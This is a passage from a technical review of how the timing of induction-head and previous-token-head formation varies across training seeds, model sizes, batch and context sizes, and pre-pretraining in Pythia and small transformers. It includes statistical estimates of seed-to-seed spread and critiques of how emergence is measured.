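The layer where the head forms varies much more across seeds. At 14M, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Rivière and Trott found a roughly even split between the same two layers. Across sizes, Trott found some tendency for the heads to appear in the middle layers, but little consistency overall.

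Starting with the same attention weights doesn't determine where these heads form either. The three baseline runs in *What Survives the Reset* began with the same random weights everywhere except in their token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. They also differed in data order and tokenizer. They had no induction heads or previous-token heads in common.

The pattern can appear at a consistent time across seeds even if a different head develops it first in each run. If many heads could take on the role, the model's emergence time depends on whichever forms first, and the earliest of many possible times can vary little between runs. This might also help explain why larger models, which have more heads, start earlier, but none of these studies tests that explanation.

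### How much variation the checkpoints could hide

The order of the two steps in the circuit also appears stable. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked both kinds of head in five Pythia runs, covering three sizes and two versions of the Pile. The previous-token score passed its warning level before copying improved, and copying improved sharply at about 2.1 billion tokens in all five runs. According to the paper, public suites cannot show how timing varies between seeds because they contain only one run of each configuration. PolyPythias has several runs of each configuration, but its checkpoints are still far apart when the circuit forms.

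A related study, *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), examines an early period in which models do worse than chance on the John-and-Mary task. All nine of the 160M PolyPythias runs tested went through it, with their lowest accuracy ranging from about 15% to 36%. The released checkpoints were too widely spaced to show this period in detail, so the researchers trained another 160M model and saved it every 50 steps. Its accuracy was lowest at step 2,850, according to the release page, *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, but this more precise timing comes from only one seed.

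For previous-token attention, the nine 14M seeds do provide a rough upper limit on the spread. Suppose the logarithm of the time of steepest rise varies between seeds according to a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, centred midway between steps 1,000 and 2,000 on a logarithmic scale. The probability that all nine seeds fall between those steps is

$$P = \left[\,2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 2}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right]^9$$

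where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Spread between seeds (σ) | One seed falls in the interval | All nine do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (about 10%) | over 99.9% | over 99% |
| 0.2 | 92% | 46% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 61% | 1% |

A spread of 40% would be hard to reconcile with these results, even with the centre in the most favourable place, but they are easily consistent with a spread of 20% or one close to zero. The calculation is approximate, since a rise that straddles a checkpoint could be assigned to either side, and it applies only to the smallest model.

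These studies give good evidence that previous-token attention appears at about the same stage in every seed, and that it comes before copying in the runs where researchers tracked both. But they don't measure how many steps apart it appears in different seeds, or when the induction head appears in each of the ten seeds. Baherwani and colleagues use the same fifty runs to measure when copying succeeds, which can vary between seeds even when the attention patterns appear at similar times.

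## Ten Pythia seeds: when copying succeeds

Baherwani and colleagues measured when each of the fifty runs first answers a prompt correctly. Runs of the same size do so at widely scattered points in training, and some of the smaller runs never do. Trott found that previous-token attention begins to rise near step 1,000 in every seed. These findings seem to conflict largely because the two studies dated different events and used different kinds of measure.

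### Four prompts and fifty runs

Baherwani and colleagues chose one prompt for each of four abilities.

| Ability | Prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| String copying | A string of numbers, then the same string without its last token | Some small runs never succeed; all ten do at 160M and at 410M |
| In-context repetition | "atten-" followed by "tion", and later "atten-" again | Succeeds early, even in small models |
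| List continuation | A numbered list that needs its next entry | Succeeds abruptly, and sooner in larger models |
| The John-and-Mary task | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Often missing in most seeds, even at about the size of GPT-2 small (124M) |

A run counts as having an ability if the right token is the most probable of the roughly 50,000 in its vocabulary at the final checkpoint. For those runs, the point of emergence is

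$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \arg\max_y\, p_t(y \mid x) = y^*\}$$

where x is the prompt, y* is the right token and p_t gives the model's probabilities at step t.

Baherwani and colleagues found this point by binary search. They tested a checkpoint midway through the list, then moved to the earlier half if the answer was right and the later half if it was wrong. They repeated this until they had two neighbouring checkpoints where the model answered wrongly at the earlier one and correctly at the later one, and they recorded the midpoint between them as the date. This takes about eight tests per run instead of 154.

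In all four tasks, larger models succeeded earlier on average. Baherwani and colleagues plot the individual runs but don't quantify the spread between seeds. A companion essay, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), describes one 410M run on the string-copying prompt. The probability of the right token stayed near zero "for most of training" and then rose very quickly to about 0.6. If "most" means more than half, the jump came after step 71,500, or about 150 billion tokens. Previous-token attention had formed long before then.

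Pythia's checkpoint spacing matters much less for events this late, because at step 50,000 a gap of 1,000 steps is only 2% of the step count. Rounding to the nearest checkpoint therefore can't explain any wide scatter in late successes. The spacing matters more for in-context repetition, because its early successes fall where the checkpoints are relatively far apart.

Success in all ten runs is also weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. If each run had a 74% chance of solving the prompt, all ten would still solve it about one time in twenty.

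Baherwani and colleagues attribute the scatter to the models' random initialisation. They add that emergence is "not quite random" in the way a coin flip at each training step would be, because it depends on when the model learns particular attention patterns. But the seeds also differ in batch composition, so the initial weights may not be the only cause.

### Moving attention maps back one checkpoint

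Baherwani and colleagues then tested whether changes in attention cause the sudden success. They compared the first successful checkpoint with the one just before it, in four steps:

1. Run the prompt through the successful checkpoint and record each head's attention map, the full set of weights from every token to the tokens before it.
2. Run the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but replace one head's map with the recorded one. If S is the old map, S′ the new one and V the old model's value vectors (the information the head can move), the head's output changes from SV to S′V. The rest of the model runs on its old weights.
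3. Record how much the probability of the right token rises, and repeat this for every head.
4. Rank the heads by this rise, then replace the maps of the top K heads together, with K up to 16.

Before ranking the heads, Baherwani and colleagues removed those that were turning into attention sinks, meaning any head whose attention to the first token had increased from every position in the prompt. The 410M model has 384 heads, and their figures for chance overlap imply that only about 120 to 270 remained, depending on the seed.

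Replacing 16 maps recovered most of the gain between the two checkpoints, and replacing fewer generally recovered less. According to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*, two heads were enough to recover most of the gain in the 410M copying run. One attended to the previous token and the other to the token the model had to copy.

This is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck just before the model succeeded on this prompt. The earlier checkpoint's value vectors, output matrices and feed-forward blocks could already turn the right attention pattern into the right answer, but the checkpoint couldn't yet produce that pattern itself.

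The test is weaker evidence about how the model overcame the bottleneck. A copying head's attention map already contains the location of the answer. To produce that map itself, a model needs suitable query and key weights in the head, and earlier layers that supply the information the head compares. Patching the map bypasses these steps, so the decisive weight change could have been anywhere upstream of the map, including in a feed-forward block. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the recovery, which makes a large recovery more likely.

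*Copying Before Suppression* also takes the attention head that most helps to suppress the repeated name ("John") in the finished model, and copies its query, key, value and output weights into the checkpoint that does worst on the John-and-Mary task. The early model still has to compute its own attention map. Copying this one head closes 35% of the gap between the early and final preference for the right name at 160M, 68% at 410M and 41% at 1B. Learning within a single head can therefore account for much of the improvement on this task, though a good deal also depends on changes elsewhere.

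Neither experiment explains why one seed learns the pattern tens of thousands of steps before another. Each compares two checkpoints of one run and shows what the later one has that the earlier one lacks. Explaining the difference between seeds would require comparisons between runs.

### Different prompts, different dates

The training step at which copying succeeds depends on the prompt as well as the run. Baherwani and colleagues found that prompts for the same task succeed at different steps, and gave this as their reason for using only one prompt per task. They suggest that a model may learn copying all at once but learn to recognise the various prompts that call for it at different rates.

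To check whether the mechanism was similar across prompts, they compared the top 16 heads for different copying prompts in the 410M runs. The two sets had between 2 and 10 heads in common, depending on the seed. On average, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both sets was 0.23, against 0.05 for heads chosen at random. A run therefore tends to use some of the same heads for prompts it solves at different times, but many of the heads differ.

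The comparison covers only seven of the ten 410M runs because Baherwani and colleagues excluded those that did not solve every copying prompt. All ten had solved the prompt in the main experiment. One of the three excluded runs is seed 3, which had spikes in training loss. Seed 4, the only other run with such spikes, solved every prompt.

Using one prompt probably exaggerates how much the runs differ in general copying ability. Suppose the logarithm of the time at which run i solves prompt j is

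$$\log t_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

where μ is a typical value, a_i is how late the run is on all prompts, b_j is how late the prompt is in all runs, and c_ij is a delay specific to that run on that prompt. The spread between runs is then √(σ_a² + σ_c²) on a single prompt and √(σ_a² + σ_c²/m) when averaged over m prompts, where the σ's are the standard deviations of the a's and c's. If σ_a were 0.2 and σ_c were 0.4, one prompt would show a spread of 0.45, while an average over 25 prompts would show 0.22. These numbers are only an illustration. Estimating the real ones would require dates for many prompts in every run, and Baherwani and colleagues report how the heads overlap but not how the dates vary.

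### Abilities that come and go

Binary search works only if a run that starts giving the right answer never goes back to a wrong one. If a run switches from wrong to right twice, the search finds one of the two switches, depending on which checkpoints it tests. Baherwani and colleagues say they verified that runs don't go back to wrong answers, but they give no details.

Relapses do happen on other measures. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, followed a million individual predictions through five runs of a 124-million-parameter model. The loss on a single token often had sharp rises as well as falls, and some predictions got worse for long periods. These changes tended to come at similar points in all five runs. A relapse can therefore be a regular part of learning a particular example, and averaging over more seeds won't necessarily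 remove it.

The early fall below chance on the John-and-Mary task is a relapse of this kind, though it appears only when the test compares the probabilities of the two names. *Copying Before Suppression* describes a deeper fall on prompts that state the capitals of two places and then require the first capital again. Accuracy in choosing between the two capitals was 57% at step 512, 8% at step 3,000 and 92% at the end of training.

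The stricter test that Baherwani and colleagues used gives some protection, because a model is unlikely to pass it by luck. At the low point of Pythia 160M on the John-and-Mary task, the most probable next token was neither name on 98.67% of prompts, so a run had almost no success to lose at that stage.

A safer rule is to require success at several checkpoints in a row. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) counts a task as learned once accuracy has stayed at 50% or more for three consecutive checkpoints. The steps at which models learned hard tasks still typically differed by 300 to 3,600 across three seeds, so brief successes are not the only source of variation. Testing every checkpoint would also resolve the uncertainty and is practical for at least the smallest models, as Rivière and Trott showed with Pythia 14M.

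### Runs that never succeed

A run that fails to copy at the final checkpoint, step 143,000, has no emergence date. If it would have succeeded with more training, copying would have emerged after that step. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Leaving censored runs out of an average makes copying appear to emerge earlier at a given model size than it does, because it excludes the slowest runs.

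As an invented example, suppose six of ten small runs succeed at steps 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 60,000, 90,000 and 120,000, and the other four never do. The average over the successes is 60,000. The median of all ten, counting each failure as later than the last checkpoint, is 105,000. A larger model whose ten runs all succeeded, at an average of 60,000, would look no faster by the average but much faster by the median.

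The average dates for small models on string copying are therefore probably too early, and larger models have a greater advantage than those averages suggest. The spread between seeds at small sizes is probably also too narrow, since it omits the late end of the distribution. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that final performance often splits into clusters of successes and failures. They avoid a similar problem by reporting the share of successful runs separately from how well those runs perform. A study of timing could likewise report the share of seeds that learn to copy separately from when they learn it.

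Some of the failed runs may have learned to copy and then lost the ability, in which case they are not censored. The definition requires a right answer at the final checkpoint, so a run that learned to copy at step 20,000 but could no longer do it by step 143,000 would count as never having learned. This is a real possibility for the smaller models, because Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M, and dropped most in the smallest models. A full scan of the failed runs would show which of them had succeeded earlier.

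### Early attention and late copying

Results on the simplest of the four tasks agree with the studies of attention heads. In-context repetition appears early even in small models, as one would expect if every seed forms a basic induction circuit early. The prompt is not ideal, though, because "tion" is a likely ending for "atten-" even without copying. A model could pass partly by having learned which word pieces go together, and models learn such pairs before they learn to copy. A prompt of random tokens would have ruled this out.

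String copying comes later. Baherwani and colleagues also trained new 160M models from four seeds for 5,000 steps, testing them every ten steps. In-context repetition appeared in these runs, but string copying never did. The researchers suspect this is because they trained on a web corpus called C4 instead of the Pile. 5,000 steps may also have been too few.

The 410M run's late success at copying shows that forming a first previous-token head is not enough. Around the time of that success, one of the heads that mattered changed from spreading its attention almost evenly to attending to the previous token. But Trott found strong previous-token attention in every 410M seed far earlier in training, so this head was probably not the run's first previous-token head. Either the model needed another one, or an existing one only then began to work on this kind of prompt. In OLMo 1B, previous-token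 heads kept forming long after the first.

When a circuit appears to form also depends on how high the threshold for success is set and on what is measured. *Copying Before Suppression* tracks the head in Pythia 160M that suppresses the repeated name. Between steps 2,000 and 3,000, the head's attention to the second mention of that name rose from under 1% to 85%, close to the final 93%. But at step 3,000, its direct effect on the name's logit was only about a fifth of its eventual size.

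To be the most probable token, the right name must also have a higher probability than every other word that could follow "gave a drink to", such as "the". By the end of training, Pythia 160M nearly always gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, but Baherwani and colleagues found that most seeds of about this size often fail their test. The choice of success criterion can therefore determine whether and when an ability appears to emerge.

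A high mark can also turn small differences between seeds into large differences in timing. The following numbers are an illustration, not data. Three runs improve along parallel straight lines, with one always 0.05 above the middle run and another always 0.05 below it. The middle run starts from zero at step 1,000, and success means reaching a score of 0.5. If the score rises by r per step, a fixed difference δ in score shifts the crossing time by

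$$\Delta t = \frac{\delta}{r}$$

| | Steep curve (0.1 per 100 steps) | Shallow curve (0.1 per 10,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Upper run succeeds | step 1,450 | step 46,000 |
| Middle run succeeds | step 1,500 | step 51,000 |
| Lower run succeeds | step 1,550 | step 56,000 |
| Range in steps | 100 | 10,000 |
| Range relative to the middle run | 7% | 20% |

The seeds differ by the same amount in both columns, but the range in steps is a hundred times larger on the shallow curve. On Pythia's checkpoint grid, all three runs in the first column would appear to succeed at the same step. Relative to how long success takes, the range is only three times larger on the shallow curve, so part of the apparent randomness of late abilities comes from counting in steps. If the shallow curves levelled off just above 0.5, the lower run might never reach the threshold and would count as a failure, despite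 being only 0.05 behind.

This effect could explain much of the scatter, and some of the failures, on prompts where the models shift toward the right answer slowly. The five runs that Chang and colleagues trained offer some support for this. Predictions that the models learned later also had learning curves that differed more between runs, with a correlation of 0.43, but this correlation is based on the distance between whole curves, not the spread in dates.

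It doesn't explain the 410M copying run. The probability jumps from near zero to 0.6 in a short interval, and on such a steep curve a small difference in score barely changes the timing. If other seeds jump just as sharply at very different steps, they must differ in something that happens before the jump. They might form the extra heads at different times, or some quantity that grows slowly without showing up in the probability, such as the strength of the match between queries and keys, might reach a threshold sooner in some runs than in others.

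The released checkpoints are close enough together to study how the timing of late copying differs across seeds. This would involve scoring every head and recording the probability of the right token at each checkpoint, in all ten seeds and on many prompts. Measuring how much the seeds differ in when simple repetition first appears would require checkpoints saved far more often around step 1,000.

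## Language models trained to measure the timing

Researchers who train their own models can save checkpoints closer to the moment the circuit forms and change one setting at a time. Aoyama and colleagues did this with GPT-2-style models and found that batch size and context size predict fairly well when induction heads begin to form, and that model size has no detectable effect. They also repeated some runs with new seeds, which gives a direct but rough estimate of how much the timing varies between seeds.

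### Batch size, context size and the start of the climb

The models had 50, 125 or 350 million parameters and 2, 12 or 24 layers, respectively. Aoyama and colleagues trained each from scratch on a billion tokens of English web text, with the same peak learning rate. Batch size, the number of sequences per update, ranged from 4 to 512, and context size from 4 to 2,048 tokens. Training every combination would have taken too much compute, so in the small model they varied batch size with context size fixed at 1,024 tokens, and context size with batch size fixed at 16 sequences. They saved each model 30 times, mostly every million tokens up to 10 million, then every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million after that.

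Their three-piece fit to the prefix-matching curve gives the point where the climb begins (the first knot) and the slope of the climb. With larger batches, the climb began after fewer updates, with no clear effect on its slope. Longer contexts made the climb start earlier and made it steeper. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no head's prefix-matching score rose above chance.

A longer context puts more text into each update, but it also puts more repeated pairs (A B … A B) into each sequence. To separate the two effects, Aoyama and colleagues held batch and context fixed and varied the share of sequences containing a repeated pair by selecting the training data. More repetition made the climb steeper (a rank correlation of 0.93) but had no significant effect on when it began (−0.64, p = 0.12). They conclude that the amount of text per update determines when the climb begins and repetition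 determines its speed. The evidence is good for speed but weaker for the start, because the correlation of −0.64 could well reflect a real effect that they tested too few settings to confirm.

Repetition also determines whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text, varying how often a token recurred and how often it was followed by the same token as before. Heads formed only when both were high enough, and the second mattered more than twice as much as the first. In stretches of 1,024 tokens, a recurring token was followed by the same token as before about 54% of the time in the Pile, which Pythia was trained on, but only 14% of the time in the web text used for these models. Pythia's heads may therefore strengthen faster once they start to form.

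To predict the start of the climb, Aoyama and colleagues fitted a straight line in logarithms to 35 models: 15 of their small ones, seven each at 125M and 350M, and six Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The result is

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

where U is the number of updates before the climb begins, B is the batch size and C is the context size. Doubling the context brings the start forward by about 35% in updates but delays it by about 30% in tokens.

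They tested the law by fitting it to 28 of the models and predicting the other seven, repeating this five times. It explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the held-out models. This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy because many of the models share a batch and context size. When a 125M model was held out, the 50M or 350M model with the same batch and context size was often still used in the fit. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the law generalizes across model sizes than that it generalizes to new batch and context sizes.

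Aoyama and colleagues also fitted a law of the same form to copying accuracy. With a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, the two laws predict that induction attention starts at about 2,900 updates and accurate copying at about 9,200. For Pythia, which used a much larger batch and a longer context, the figures are about 410 and 450. If this is right, the long delay before some Pythia runs succeed at string copying does not reflect a general lag between attention and copying. Accuracy is a crude measure at large batch sizes, though. Judged by accuracy, the model trained with a batch of 512 seemed not to have learned copying, even though the average rank of the correct token improved abruptly.

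### Three seeds in six settings

Aoyama and colleagues trained six of the settings with two additional seeds. These runs used the 50M model, which has only two layers.

Their results table gives means from 2.910 to 4.308 and standard deviations from 0.008 to 0.064. The heading describes these as numbers of updates, but they must be base-10 logarithms. If 4.308 were a natural logarithm, it would mean 74 updates, or about 76,000 tokens at that setting, which is before the first checkpoint at 250,000 tokens. As a base-10 logarithm, it means about 20,300 updates, reasonably close to the law's 16,000. The standard deviations then correspond to spreads of about 2% to 16%.

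The last column below applies the earlier rounding formula, ln(b/a)/√12, to the checkpoints on either side of each mean.

| Batch, context | Mean start (updates) | Predicted by the law | Spread between seeds | Spread from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 64 | 20,300 | 16,000 | 15% | 12% |
| 16, 256 | 6,700 | 6,800 | 16% | 12% |
| 16, 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,900 | 7% | 5% |
| 16, 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,900 | 2% | 3% |
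| 128, 1,024 | 970 | 1,350 | 5% | 20% |
| 512, 1,024 | 810 | 810 | 8% | 6% |

In five of the six settings, the spread between seeds is close to what checkpoint spacing alone would produce. The comparison isn't exact, because the fitted knot can fall between checkpoints. But the knot's position is less certain where checkpoints are further apart, so much of the measured spread could be measurement error. The spacing could also hide real differences between seeds. With a batch size of 128, the climb began between the checkpoints at 100 and 200 million tokens, and three runs that began climbing at different points in that gap could still give similar fitted knots.

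Three seeds give a very imprecise estimate of the spread. If the logarithms of the start times follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to more than six times it. A measured 7% could therefore come from a true spread of 4% or of more than 40%. Pooling all six settings gives about 10%, with an interval of roughly 7 to 17%. This assumes that every setting has the same true spread and that the six estimates are independent. Independence is doubtful if all six settings used the same three seeds.

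The best estimate for this small model is a spread of around 10%, some of it due to measurement. That fits the nine seeds of Pythia 14M, whose checkpoints were easily consistent with a spread of 20% or less in previous-token attention. But this two-layer model has only eight heads in its second layer that could complete the circuit, and the spread could be different in models with hundreds of heads. Aoyama and colleagues also didn't vary the initial weights and the data order separately, so their test can't distinguish the effects of the two.

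The table also shows that variation between seeds is not the main source of the law's errors. With a batch size of 16 and a context length of 2,048, the climb began about 50% later than predicted, but its start differed by only 2% between seeds. The exponent for batch size also depends more on which settings are included in the fit than on the seed. When Aoyama and colleagues refitted the law to these six settings, the exponent changed from −0.37 to −0.47, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 between seeds.

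### The law and Pythia's checkpoints

For Pythia, B is 1,024 and C is 2,048, so

$$\ln U = 13.26 - 0.37\ln 1{,}024 - 0.62\ln 2{,}048 \approx 5.97$$

which gives about 390 updates, or 410 with the unrounded coefficients. At 2.1 million tokens per update, the climb would begin at about 0.8 billion tokens.

This is earlier than most dates from the public checkpoints. Yin and Steinhardt place induction heads near step 1,000, and Olsson and colleagues found the transition at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in their larger models. Much of the gap comes from dating different parts of the same rise. Suppose a head scores 0.1 at step 512 and 0.6 at step 1,000. A straight line through those points reaches zero at step 414, so the first knot would fall there, but most people reading the curve would say the head appeared by step 1,000. Li's measurements of Pythia 160M and 410M agree with a start near step 400,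 since they show no sign of the circuit up to about 0.5 billion tokens and a partly formed previous-token head at step 512. Xu found an even earlier sign in Pythia 1B, where one of the three heads in the final circuit already passed the selectivity screen at 0.5 billion tokens, though that screen is lenient.

The agreement doesn't independently confirm the law, because the fit included six Pythia models. The straight line may also not hold at Pythia's end of the range. In the seed test, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 brought the start forward by only 11%, compared with 35% under the law. Raising the batch from 128 to 512 brought it forward by 16%, compared with 40%. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that very large batches stop improving the gradient much, and that long contexts make the earlier token harder to find. With a batch of 128, the longest contexts even seemed to delay the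 start, although the researchers stress that the cause is uncertain. Extending the flatter trends in the last row of the table to Pythia's settings gives a start at about 660 updates, or 1.4 billion tokens.

Learning-rate warm-up also complicates the comparison, because the law has no term for it. In Aoyama and colleagues' models, the learning rate peaked after 10 million tokens, before induction heads began to form at any setting in the seed test. Pythia's learning rate takes 1,430 steps to peak, so at step 400 the models were training at less than a third of their peak rate.

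Models that were not used to fit the law provide a better test. The randomly initialised models in *What Survives the Reset* have 127 million parameters and a different architecture, and they trained with batches of 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The law predicts that their induction heads start to form at about 2,450 updates, or 40 million tokens. The heads formed between about 15 and 30 million words, or roughly 21 to 42 million tokens. The prediction is about the right size but probably somewhat late, since the law should predict the start of that interval and 40 million tokens is near its end.

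### Do larger models start earlier?

Aoyama and colleagues conclude that the start does not depend on model size, but their results rule out only a strong dependence, not a moderate one. When they included size in the regression, its exponent was −0.0027 (p = 0.97), which implies that a model ten times larger would start less than 1% sooner. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.130 to 0.125, so a model ten times larger could start anywhere from 26% sooner to 33% later.

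Two studies of Pythia suggest otherwise. Trott found that previous-token attention starts earlier in larger models, and Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models succeed sooner on all four of their prompts. The three studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because they measured different events. A larger model could begin to form its induction heads at the usual time and still reach a high standard of copying sooner if its scores rise more steeply. Trott did find steeper curves in larger models. That steepness may also have made their onsets look earlier, whereas the first knot is much less sensitive to slope.

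The two estimates are also fairly close. If Trott's coefficient of −0.18 is an exponent of the same kind, its 95% interval is roughly −0.28 to −0.08, which overlaps with Aoyama and colleagues' interval. Both intervals would then include an exponent of −0.1, which would make a tenfold larger model start about 20% sooner.

Measuring a different event does not fully explain the disagreement about copying. Aoyama and colleagues repeated their regression with copying accuracy and again found no significant effect of size, with an exponent of −0.015 and an interval from −0.188 to 0.157. For the average rank of the correct token, the estimate was in the direction of later starts in larger models, but it was not significant (0.13, p = 0.19). However, both measures date the first improvement on random repeated tokens, whereas Baherwani and colleagues dated complete success on one prompt, which in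 some runs came tens of thousands of steps later. Larger models could gain an advantage during that time.

The regression could also hide a real head start for larger models. Aoyama and colleagues trained models of at most three sizes at any one batch and context size, and every model above 350M is a Pythia model with the largest batch in the data. If the benefit of larger batches levels off, Pythia models will start later than a straight line predicts. The regression estimate for size could absorb part of that delay, which would offset the head start. Pythia's developers also gave larger models lower peak learning rates, which could slow them down. Neither effect would appear in a comparison of 50M and 350M models with the same settings, but that comparison covers only a sevenfold range in size. The 50M model is also unusual because about three-quarters of its parameters are in the token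 embeddings.

Settling the question would require training models of several sizes, spanning at least a factor of 100, with the same data, batch size, context length and warm-up. Each size would need several seeds and checkpoints every 10 to 50 steps around the start. A learning rate that suits a small model may be too high for a large one, so the comparison should be run both with a shared rate and with a rate tuned for each size. Researchers could then time the circuits' formation by the first knot, a fixed threshold and copying accuracy in the same runs. If larger models were earlier only by the threshold and copying accuracy, each side's finding would be correct for the measure it used.

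Few seeds are needed if the spread is as small as the seed test suggests. An 80% chance of detecting an exponent of −0.1 between two model sizes that differ tenfold would require about five runs per size if timing varies by 10% across seeds, and about thirteen if it varies by 20%. The runs could stop after a few billion tokens.

### A Pythia 14M run saved every 100 steps

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, retrained Pythia 14M and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 because the released checkpoints were too far apart between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Near step 1,000, this reduces the spread caused by rounding timings to saved checkpoints from about 20% to about 3%. They used different hardware and a different ordering of the Pile, so the new checkpoints don't show what happened between the original ones.

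Lee and colleagues wanted to know when learning from one example begins to affect predictions on another. At each checkpoint they made many small random changes to the weights and recorded whether the losses on two tokens rose and fell together. Their test sequences were random tokens repeated once, and no two sequences shared a token. If the losses on the repeated halves of two such sequences move together, the model probably uses the same copying mechanism for both.

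This link between repeated halves appeared suddenly, peaked and then levelled off, while the links involving unrepeated tokens stayed weak. Just before the link appeared, prefix-matching scores began to rise in the heads that would become induction heads. Attention also changed first in Aoyama and colleagues' models.

The same measure gave a much earlier signal on the released checkpoints. Using ordinary text, Lee and colleagues saw the link between repeated patterns begin to change at step 128, or about 0.27 billion tokens, and interpreted this as the start of the induction circuit. That seems too early, given that Li found no induction attention in larger Pythia models at almost twice as many tokens. Many repeated pairs in real text are common pairs that a model can predict without copying. The retrained run avoids this problem by using random sequences.

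The retrained run is a single run, so it can't show how much the timing varies between seeds, but it does show that the measurement is feasible. Nine more runs like it would give the spread for Pythia 14M directly, with checkpoints close enough together to detect a difference of 5 or 10%.

### Starting with the circuit already in place

Seeds normally change the starting weights at random. *What Survives the Reset* varied them deliberately, by training each model in two stages. In the first stage, called pre-pretraining, a "donor" model learned from up to 100 million words of text or symbols. The donor then got a new tokenizer, token embeddings and output layer, and trained on fresh English text. This second stage used three seeds, each of which changed the embeddings, the data order and the tokenizer.

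Pre-pretraining made induction appear earlier only when the donor already had an induction circuit. Donors trained on English or on sequences of part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on) had one, and they recovered it early in the second stage, well before the randomly initialised models formed theirs. A donor trained on Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of matching brackets, had no such circuit, and its induction heads formed no earlier than those of a randomly initialised model.

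The inherited weights also determined where the induction heads ended up. With the English donor, three of the four induction heads found across the second-stage runs were present in every run, and the average overlap between two runs was 0.83. The average overlap was 0.87 with the part-of-speech donor and zero for the runs that shared random starting weights.

The researchers then copied parts of the English donor into a random model, and measured how much of the donor's advantage in predicting text remained after 30 million words:

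| Parts copied from the donor | Share of the advantage |
|---|---|
| First layer only | 14% |
| First layer and four induction heads | 39% |
| First layer and two previous-token heads | 64% |
| First layer and all six heads | 79% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% |

Previous-token heads improved predictions far more than induction heads, which did hardly better than random ones. This suggests that a model with working previous-token heads can quickly form the rest of the circuit, and that much of the usual delay comes from forming the previous-token heads. Olsson and colleagues' results with "smeared key" models also suggested this. The evidence in the table is indirect, though, because it shows prediction quality and not the training step at which the heads formed.

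The first layer's feed-forward block adds nearly the same vector at every position. Previous-token heads in later layers use this constant vector to attend by position, regardless of which tokens are there. When the researchers switched the block off, the score of one previous-token head fell from 0.99 to 0.03. Replacing the block's output with its average brought the score back up, to 1.00. A model of this type must therefore learn to produce the constant vector before the two kinds of head can work, and a delay in learning it could delay the whole circuit.

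In a final test, the researchers wrote a circuit by hand into random weights, using measurements from the donor but none of its weights. Its induction heads scored between 0.74 and 0.81 before any training. After 30 million words, the model predicted text as well as the full donor. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, also varied less across the three seeds, from 70.1 to 71.3, compared with 86.0 to 92.4 for models that started from random weights alone. Some of the wider range may reflect timing, because those models had only just formed their circuits and any that formed them late would have had less time to benefit, but three seeds are too few to confirm this.

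These results show that starting weights can control both when and where induction heads form, as a deterministic account requires. But these starting weights already contained all or most of a working circuit. Ordinary random weights differ from each other far less, and starting runs from the same random weights did not determine where the induction heads formed.

Baherwani and colleagues also tried pre-pretraining in their four-seed 160M runs. For each seed, they compared a model trained only on web text with two that started from the same random weights but trained first on artificial data, one on Shuffle-Dyck and the other on cellular automata, which are grids of coloured cells that change according to fixed rules. Both kinds of pre-pretraining made in-context repetition appear earlier, even after counting the extra training tokens. Neither consistently sped up list continuation. One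 model pre-pretrained on cellular automata succeeded at the John-and-Mary task, but the other two models with the same seed did not.

The Shuffle-Dyck result seems to conflict with *What Survives the Reset*, where the same language did not make induction heads form earlier. The "atten-" prompt may explain the difference, since a model can pass it partly without copying. In *What Survives the Reset*, the Shuffle-Dyck donor predicted text better than a random model before either had induction heads. Faster general learning could help a model succeed on this prompt earlier, even if the circuit formed no earlier. Prefix-matching scores from the same runs would show whether that happened.

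Baherwani and colleagues tested these models every ten steps, so checkpoint spacing can't account for much of the variation between their seeds. They give no figure for the spread, but they call the variation in emergence between runs high and warn that four seeds are too few for firm conclusions. The difference from the roughly 10% spread in Aoyama and colleagues' seed test may again come from relying on single prompts.

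## Small transformers on synthetic tasks

Researchers who write the rule behind a synthetic task know exactly which tokens an attention head should attend to, which nobody knows for ordinary text. They can therefore supply the right attention pattern from the start of training and measure how much of the usual delay disappears. The models are also small enough to train hundreds of times, with measurements every few steps.

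### Holding parts of the circuit in place

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to the induction circuit. Each training sequence showed two images, each followed by a label, then repeated one of the images, and the model had to give its label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so memorising them didn't help. The model had to find where the image first appeared and copy the label that followed it, as an induction circuit does with text. With 50 images and five labels, there were 78,400 different training sequences. The model had two attention layers of eight heads each and no feed-forward blocks, and a standard run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

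Accuracy first levelled off at about 50%. By then the model had learned that the answer was one of the two labels in the sequence, but not which one. Then induction heads formed and accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%.

To find out what caused the delay, Singh and colleagues clamped parts of the circuit. Clamping replaces chosen internal values with ideal ones at every training step, while the rest of the model learns around them. A toy problem shows how to read the results. Three vectors a, b and c must learn to match targets a*, b* and c*, and only their product affects the loss:

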